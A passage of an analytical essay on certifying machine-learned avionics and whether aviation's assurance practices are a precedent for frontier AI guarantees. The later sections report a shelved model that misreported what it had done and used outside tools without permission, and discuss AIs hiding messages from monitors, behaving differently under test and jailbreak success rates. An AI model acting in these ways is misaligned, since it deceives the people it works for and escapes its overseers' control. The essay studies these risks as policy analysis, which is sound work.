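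A network like this is much easier to check than one that interprets images. Embraer's engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs, so they can produce as many test cases as they like without flying or labelling anything. Collecting the 2.6 million independent samples needed for a tight bound on a sign detector would be expensive, but producing that many here would mostly take computing time. Agreement with the reference calculation doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stop, though. If the crew has been given the wrong runway condition, both the conventional calculation and the network will be wrong.

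The network may be slightly less accurate than the full calculation, though Embraer has published no figures. The system also only warns, so the pilot has to brake. An earlier Airbus system for the same purpose can also provide "active protection" if necessary, according to Airways' *EASA certifies Airbus A330 Runway Overrun Prevention System ROPS*. Embraer may have left this out to make a learned component easier to approve, or because the rules call only for alerts, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

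### Collins's altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude adviser also replaces a calculation that engineers already knew how to do. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the conventional algorithm as computationally intensive. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the network's advice. A poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper covering several technical standard orders (minimum standards for particular types of equipment). The usual assurance requirements applied in full, even though the network was a small part of a larger product. The agreement establishes which evidence the FAA will accept, but Collins would still need approval for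 equipment containing the network.

Kyle Ford of Collins told a 2025 conference panel that the adviser "wasn't a new capability" and that the aim was to test the certification route. Collins therefore chose an easy function on purpose, so its choice is weak evidence about what it would have built without certification. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that the work with the FAA took more than a year. Nobody has published how closely the network matches the slower algorithm.

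### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean, founded in Switzerland in 2016, started with a harder problem than Embraer and Collins did, because it has no reference calculation to copy. Many gliders, drones and birds don't broadcast their position, so a pilot has to see them. Daedalean's detector uses cameras to spot them and warns the pilot.

Daedalean was unusually well placed to get approval. It had worked with EASA on the W-shaped process, and with the FAA on a 140-page report about the landing guidance system described earlier. In December 2021 its American partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate for PilotEye, the aeroplane version, and EASA reviewed the application at the same time, as Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* explains. Daedalean later applied to EASA to certify Ailumina Vista, a version for small helicopters, as AIN reported in May 2025. Both versions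 are intended for level C, which is within EASA's ceiling.

The expected date kept moving:

- An early roadmap from Daedalean had traffic detection certified in 2023.
- Avidyne's founder told Aerospace Testing International that the target was "still certification this year", but that the system's novelty put this at risk.
- Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported an expected date of early 2025.
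- In June 2025 AIN gave the end of that year.
- According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager then suggested early 2026.

By autumn 2025 PilotEye had passed two of its four audits. In conventional software projects, such audits cover planning, development, verification and a final review, so the test results had yet to be examined. AOPA reported that the third audit was due to begin that summer. PilotEye does not appear to have been approved since, which means it has spent about five years in certification.

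Regulation accounts for only part of this. Avidyne was still waiting for finished systems when its founder spoke of approval within the year, so the product wasn't ready. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had tried the regulators' new concepts in practice before this project. At the 2025 Paris Air Show, he told Vertical magazine's Scerri that the company now had a certification method, developed with both agencies. Later applicants may move faster because Daedalean has already done some of the learning.

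The drone maker Destinus announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean, and completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). Destinus (2026) said that work on civil aviation would continue, but put much of its emphasis on defence. Military aircraft don't need civil certification, so Destinus can use the technology in them without waiting for EASA or the FAA. The sale isn't good evidence that certification drove Daedalean out of civil aviation, because defence demand could explain it just as well.

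Daedalean reported in 2023 that its detector tracked more than 95% of intruding aircraft and gave fewer than one false alarm an hour. A pilot who flies 100 hours a year could get almost 100 false alarms in that time. To judge whether the system is worth having, one would need to know how many of the same aircraft an unaided pilot would have seen, but Daedalean doesn't seem to have published that comparison.

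Even a detector that misses one aircraft in 20 could help, as long as pilots keep looking out of the window. Until regulators approve the detector, pilots fly without its warnings. EASA's net safety benefit policy tries to reduce this kind of problem for other equipment in small aircraft.

### Emergency landings with and without learning

Daedalean's roadmap also included landing guidance at level C in 2023 and an emergency landing system at level B in 2024. No civil authority appears to have certified either one. EASA's March 2024 guidance excluded learned items at level B, so more testing could not have made the emergency system eligible. The landing guidance could have been eligible at level C, so the exclusion doesn't explain its delay.

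Garmin had already solved much of the emergency landing problem another way. Its Autoland system takes over when a pilot becomes incapacitated or a passenger presses a button. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Five years later, AIN and AOPA reported that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI, so Autoland presumably relies on conventional software.

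Autoland finds the runway using satellite positioning and a database rather than by recognising it in an image. Hand-written rules suit this task well because the system has the runway's coordinates and can calculate a path to it. This approach limits Autoland to airports with a suitable satellite-guided approach and makes it dependent on satellite signals, which someone can jam or fake.

A camera could remove some of these restrictions. In 2025 Daedalean and the equipment maker Moog tested navigation without satellite signals on a Bell OH-58 helicopter, using a camera system to recognise features on the ground. They also tested precision landings at sites marked with a printed code. Landing on a printed marker is much easier than landing in an unfamiliar field. AIN says that satellite-based approaches can be more than five metres off and that Daedalean's system is far more accurate, but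 gives no error figure for the system.

For now, pilots therefore lack an automated emergency landing system that works without satellite guidance. There is no evidence that Autoland lands less accurately at the airports it can use. Avoiding machine learning limited when and where Autoland can be used, but may not have reduced its performance within those limits.

### Autonomous flight with little or no learning

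Companies working on self-flying aircraft have also found that they can do a great deal with conventional software. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics (2024)* argues that, across the industry, most functions needed for full autonomy are achievable with "legacy technologies".

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft. In 2023 it announced that the FAA had accepted its certification plan, and stressed that the plan involved no special conditions or exemptions. This is a clear sign that the company designed its system to fit the existing rules, but it doesn't show that the company gave up a better system based on machine learning.

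Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, uses machine learning more selectively. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby says only three functions in its autonomy system depend on it: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Everything else uses classical methods. In a demonstration, an aircraft taxiing autonomously stopped for an unexpected object without pilot action (Evans). Joby had bought the autonomy division of Xwing, whose engineers argued that networks beat hand-written software at some tasks. Joby's three uses fit that argument, since all involve interpreting the surroundings.

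Durand told the panel that the choice depends on what best serves the safety and performance of each task. If so, Joby gives up no capability by using classical functions. A filter that an engineer derives mathematically may smooth sensor readings as well as a learned one, and it is easier to check. Durand has an interest in presenting Joby's design as the best one available, but most engineers would choose the same design even without a regulator.

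EASA sees a stronger regulatory influence. It observed in Issue 02 that safety standards push some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, and it is well placed to notice because applicants discuss designs with it long before the public hears of them. This supports the claim that assurance requirements change what companies build, but it doesn't establish how much performance they lose. The loss could be almost nothing for landing on a known runway and large for spotting a glider.

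### Tools that stay on the ground

A manufacturer can also use machine learning outside the aircraft. In a presentation, Cofer (2023), of Collins, plotted possible uses of machine learning in aviation by complexity and criticality. These uses include visual inspection for defects during maintenance and monitoring equipment health, as well as collision avoidance and visual landing. The chart shows where engineers think machine learning could be useful, not which products are in service.

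More recent examples come from a competition EASA held at its AI conference in September 2026. Ryan reports that the ten finalists, chosen from 50 submissions, included a system that analyses aviation safety reports and another, Xcert AI, that helps engineers work through certification requirements. A third, FOR-DEC AI, would help cockpit crews compare options, but the pilot would make the decision.

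Ground tools can run on ordinary computers, including the graphics processors that are hard to certify for flight, and an engineer usually has time to question the output. But a crack that an inspection network misses could stay in an aircraft, particularly if inspectors come to rely on the tool.

The alternative to a ground tool is usually a person doing the same work unaided, so a maintenance company could compare the two on the same parts with known defects. Neither Cofer's chart nor Ryan's report includes such a comparison. A company that makes inspection software may never have wanted to put it on an aircraft, so a ground tool doesn't necessarily mean its maker gave up on the cockpit.

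### Time and money

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework would make a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. If Embraer's system was the first, EASA was about seven months late, a modest delay for a new kind of approval. EASA's decision came less than seven months after ANAC announced its special condition.

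Simple functions have moved faster than difficult ones. Collins needed more than a year to agree on the evidence for a level D adviser, while Avidyne's level C application for PilotEye is about five years old. The comparison isn't exact, because Collins reached an agreement on method and Avidyne is seeking approval for a complete installation. Two projects are too few to separate the effect of the assurance level from the effect of the task.

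None of these companies appears to have published what it spent on certifying a learned component, or what a conventional version would have cost. Daedalean's purchase price covers its staff, technology and prospects, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of certification.

Flight data give some indication of the expense. Jon Damush, chief executive of the avionics company uAvionix, told the 2025 panel that engineers at Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a traffic detector. If each encounter took ten minutes and involved two aircraft, that would be about 5,700 hours of flying. A developer needs much of this data to make the detector work, whatever the regulator demands, so only part of the expense goes to assurance.

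Durand hopes regulators will eventually let companies update trained models periodically without fully recertifying them. He said regulators and industry still have to define how this would work.

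## Whether these cases show that industries accept performance losses for guarantees

Manufacturers sometimes give up capability to meet safety regulations, as Tesla did with its steering features in Europe. Treating such cases as a precedent for frontier AI depends on five premises. For each premise, the table gives one observation that would support it and one that would count against it.

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
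|---|---|---|
| 1. The rules exclude learned components that would perform better than what they allow | An excluded component beats the approved alternative in a trial of the same task | The approved alternative does as well |
| 2. Manufacturers bear that loss | A company withdraws or weakens a working product to comply | The company never planned to offer the excluded function |
| 3. They bear it for the guarantee itself | A company goes beyond the rules with no gain in sales or legal protection | The company restores the function wherever the rules allow |
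| 4. The guarantee resembles the worst-case assurance that people want for advanced AI | Approval rests on a limit that holds under attack and in unforeseen situations | Approval depends on a pilot, a narrow task or a record of careful work |
| 5. The conditions behind it also hold for frontier developers | A binding rule holds back a frontier model, and every competitor obeys it | Developers drop a costly safeguard because rivals don't have it |

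*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which go through exceptionally rigorous certification. It argues that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical and should therefore meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, it concludes, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

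That argument is about what is at stake, so it doesn't depend on the first three premises. Dalrymple and colleagues think guaranteed systems could remain competitive, and they warn that companies have an incentive to skip any measure with a high "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe. They don't argue that manufacturers willingly give up performance, so anyone who cites aviation as proof that industries accept such losses is adding their own claim.

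### Whether the rules exclude better components

EASA's ceiling on assurance levels keeps learned components out of the most critical functions, however well they perform. EASA also told the September conference that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. If any of those applications fall above the ceiling, the rules exclude something better than what they allow, but EASA didn't name any.

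The few measured comparisons give mixed results. In collision avoidance, a compression method without learning matched the lookup table exactly, unlike the uncorrected networks, so excluding networks there sacrifices little performance. Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that a learned system can outperform what it replaces, but federal rules never excluded Waymo's taxis.

Nobody has built most of the excluded components, but that doesn't show that excluding them loses no performance. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial of something they can't sell, so we would expect few trials whether the loss was large or zero. Christensen and colleagues cite a survey that describes the mismatch between AI and aviation's rules as a central obstacle to deployment. This supports the claim that the rules keep components out, but it doesn't establish how good those components would have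 been. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) reports that standards bodies have concentrated on less critical uses such as route planning and predictive maintenance. The uses where exclusion might reduce performance most therefore have the least guidance.

The "shadow operations" in EASA's draft Issue 03 could help settle the question. A developer could run an excluded network on ordinary flights without connecting it to anything, then compare its output with what the crew and the existing equipment did. If pilots miss 10% of nearby aircraft and a network independently misses 5%, about 440 encounters would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Collecting them would take a tiny fraction of the flying needed to show that the network meets the failure rate required for catastrophic failures, so regulators could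 find out how much performance is lost to the ceiling long before they could safely remove it.

### Who bears the loss

Tesla weakened features that its customers were already using, which is as clear a loss as any in either industry. EASA's ceiling also ruled out Daedalean's planned emergency landing system.

Garmin, Joby and Collins mostly avoided performance losses by relying on conventional software or, in Collins's case, choosing an easy task for machine learning. These choices are sensible, but they don't show that the companies would accept a large performance loss in exchange for guarantees.

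Certification rules also apply to every manufacturer selling in the same market, so each can give up performance without losing customers to a rival that didn't. If two companies split a market worth 100 equally and a safety requirement costs each of them 10, each earns 40 instead of 50. If only one complies and loses 20 in sales to the other, it earns 20, so its loss is three times as large. Aviation mainly provides evidence about requirements that bind all competitors, whereas an AI developer making a voluntary commitment is in the position of the company that complies alone.

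The rules still favor some manufacturers over others. A limit on learned components hurts a company that relies on cameras and neural networks more than one with a good satellite-guided system, so some manufacturers have lost ground to rivals even under a common rule.

Regulators also limit the loss they will impose, as EASA and the FAA showed when they eased the approval of safety equipment for small aircraft.

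### What manufacturers get in return

Tesla kept its steering and lane-change features in markets that allowed them. If it had valued the guarantee for its own sake, it would have restricted them everywhere, so it accepted the performance loss in Europe to gain access to that market.

Legal protection is harder to separate from safety. A carmaker that voluntarily follows ISO 26262 gets both a better engineering process and better evidence for a future lawsuit. Waymo is probably the best candidate for a company that restrains itself for safety, because it chose to confine its taxis to areas it has mapped. But it also has a strong commercial reason to be careful, since a serious crash could destroy its business, as Cruise's fate suggests.

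A manufacturer's motive for accepting performance losses may not matter much to a government, because an enforced rule protects passengers equally whether the manufacturer follows it willingly or reluctantly. But the motive does affect what the precedent supports. These cases suggest that regulators can impose some performance losses without destroying an industry, but they are much weaker evidence that companies would accept such losses voluntarily.

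Customers might supply the pressure instead, by paying for safety as AI takes on more critical work. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) finds some truth in the view that safety will "take care of itself" in this way, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to be relied on. The weak demand for Level 3 cars is a discouraging example.

### How strong the guarantee is

Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to come with a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier could provide a proof, a firm upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more reliable with more computing power.

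Aviation rarely provides anything like this for software, which regulators approve mainly on the basis of the development process.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) nevertheless uses aviation as its model for regulating AI. An authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then vary those inputs at random and estimate how often the system fails, without access to its internal workings. On the small collision-avoidance networks, the tool's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

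Levy and Perl argue that aviation proves that such thresholds can work for complex systems, because a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. But regulators don't apply that figure to software, so aviation doesn't have the method of measurement they attribute to it. They also report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed under DO-178. That claim leaves out crashes in which the software did roughly what it was designed to do. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down much as its designers had specified, in response to false readings from a single sensor.

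The tool also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 wordings of a forbidden request. An ordinary user will almost never see one, but an attacker who tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 63% chance of success, and 30,000 tries raise it to 95%. A low average failure rate is therefore useful against chance failures but a poor guarantee against attackers. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem aircraft engineers don't face with a runway detector.

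Aviation also tends to have a person to fall back on. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) observes that the industry has long assumed that people make the important decisions and machines help carry them out. When EASA accepts a machine-learned advisory system, its safety assessment takes into account that the pilot can ignore the advice. By contrast, people want worst-case assurance for advanced AI largely because nobody may be able to intervene.

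A conventional fallback could take the pilot's place. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. As with the run-time monitors described earlier, engineers would only have to verify that the advanced system stays in states from which a simpler one can recover. Some AI agents have an easy fallback. A program editing files, for example, can usually just stop. Stopping doesn't help if the agent has already sent data to someone else, so engineers would still have to define which states are recoverable.

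### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the paper, criticizes the proposal in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. In his view, adding a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality.

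Ammann largely agrees about the parameters but replies that the proofs would concern what the AI proposes to do, not the network itself. The world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, engineers could avoid making a dangerous virus by refusing to make any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. Ammann acknowledges that this rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, which is the same kind of capability loss as braking early for an obstacle that a network could have steered around.

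Another of Ammann's safeguards would limit an AI's capabilities more. An AI could hide a message in its choice between several correct answers, so it would have to either prove that its answer is the only correct one or decline to answer. This would work for some mathematical and engineering problems, but it would exclude anything with more than one good solution, including most writing and design.

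Ammann lists passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as areas where the approach is already useful or soon could be, and concedes that it suits chatbots poorly because language is too open-ended. In a reply to the post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general to show that they are important. This objection is a serious problem for the aviation comparison, because aviation gets its strongest guarantees by first narrowing the task, which would remove what makes a frontier model valuable.

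Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answers that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness, so only mathematical proof can be good enough. He proposes that a gatekeeper between the AI and the world allow an action only if there is a valid proof that it meets the specification. He may be right that safety requires such proofs, but they may still be unavailable.

Other writers borrow less from aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats aviation's thorough documentation and outside validation as a model for making AI development more transparent. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that aviation's requirements transfer only to the documents that govern AI systems, such as an AI agent's standing instructions, and not to the systems themselves. Aviation requires engineers to requalify a software tool, or show that its approval still holds, when the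 conditions of its use change. The paper proposes that governing documents expire in a similar way. Both proposals are practical because they borrow aviation's process without promising a worst-case guarantee, but for the same reason neither can justify demanding one.

### Whether frontier developers are in the same position

An aviation authority can refuse approval before a product goes on sale, and the applicant can specify what the product should do. Joshua Achiam, of OpenAI, has argued that AI developers should write detailed specifications too, and called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes".

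*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies with the example of an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. An engineer can specify what a sensor must measure, how often and how accurately, but nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business. An AI that can invent such a business is valuable because nobody has to specify how to run it. The essay still argues that deep understanding and realistic testing are the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI.

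Specifying only what the AI must not do wouldn't get round this, according to the essay, because nobody can verify "don't break the law" to engineering standards either. A commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of hack. This is closer to what aviation does and seems more promising, but success on one such task wouldn't establish how the system behaves elsewhere.

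Developers of general-purpose models would also lose more than aircraft makers by leaving out capabilities. An aircraft maker can omit automatic braking from a taxiing aid and still sell the aircraft, but customers buy a general-purpose model for its range of abilities. Hatfield-Dodds calls replacing such models with verified software "uncompetitive" wherever machine learning works best. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers could spread much of the cost over many models. If a specification costs 100 to write and each check costs 5, verification costs 15 per model when ten models share the specification. The saving disappears if every new use needs its own specification, which is likely because users keep finding new uses for these models.

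A binding rule could at least stop rivals from undercutting a cautious developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks worse, and called for slower capabilities progress. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies, and has since proposed legislation to Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. The proposals include a speed limit on using AI to build the next AI, and Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, a small voluntary sacrifice, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

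If the United States does regulate AI, it might not follow aviation's approach. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA mainly polices firms' conduct, so a similar body for AI wouldn't necessarily approve each model before release.

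Another difference is how fast the technology changes. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard was still a draft after seven years of work. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A standard that took seven years to write would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

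All of these conditions could change. Aviation's rules developed over decades, and *Catastrophic Liability* notes that past failures shaped them. AI could acquire similar institutions after a disaster, but people ask for worst-case assurance because they don't want to learn from a disaster first.

### Two AI developers that gave something up

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the decision came amid growing fears that AI could greatly increase hacking.

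Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so it could measure the difference on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The aviation companies haven't published this kind of comparison. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers such an account unusual for a model launch. The loss was modest, undoing only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot was also trying to remove the hacking skill itself, whereas an aviation manufacturer gives up desirable performance to get assurance. On an ordinary coding test, the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so the cut doesn't seem to have removed much that Moonshot's customers want.

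A lower score doesn't limit what an attacker can do with the model. If the model's chances on different flaws are independent, an attacker who tries three will fail on all of them 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.09% for the uncut version. The attacker could also train the downloaded model on the missing material or use DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot can't recall the weights of its own model once they have been downloaded. A guarantee would have to cover all of these possibilities.

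In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

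Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

This is better evidence of accepting a loss than most of the aviation cases. OpenAI withheld a finished model that was more capable than its earlier ones, even though no common rule required its rivals to do the same. It probably also had a commercial motive, because an agent that deceives customers is a bad product. The loss was also limited, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

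OpenAI avoided a known problem but got no guarantee about the models it kept selling. Its tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, but they didn't establish an upper limit on how often the predecessor deceives people. OpenAI also set the standard itself and can change it. An aircraft maker that fails a certification test has to satisfy an outside authority before it can sell the design, and even then the approval covers only the conditions that the maker and the authority have written down.
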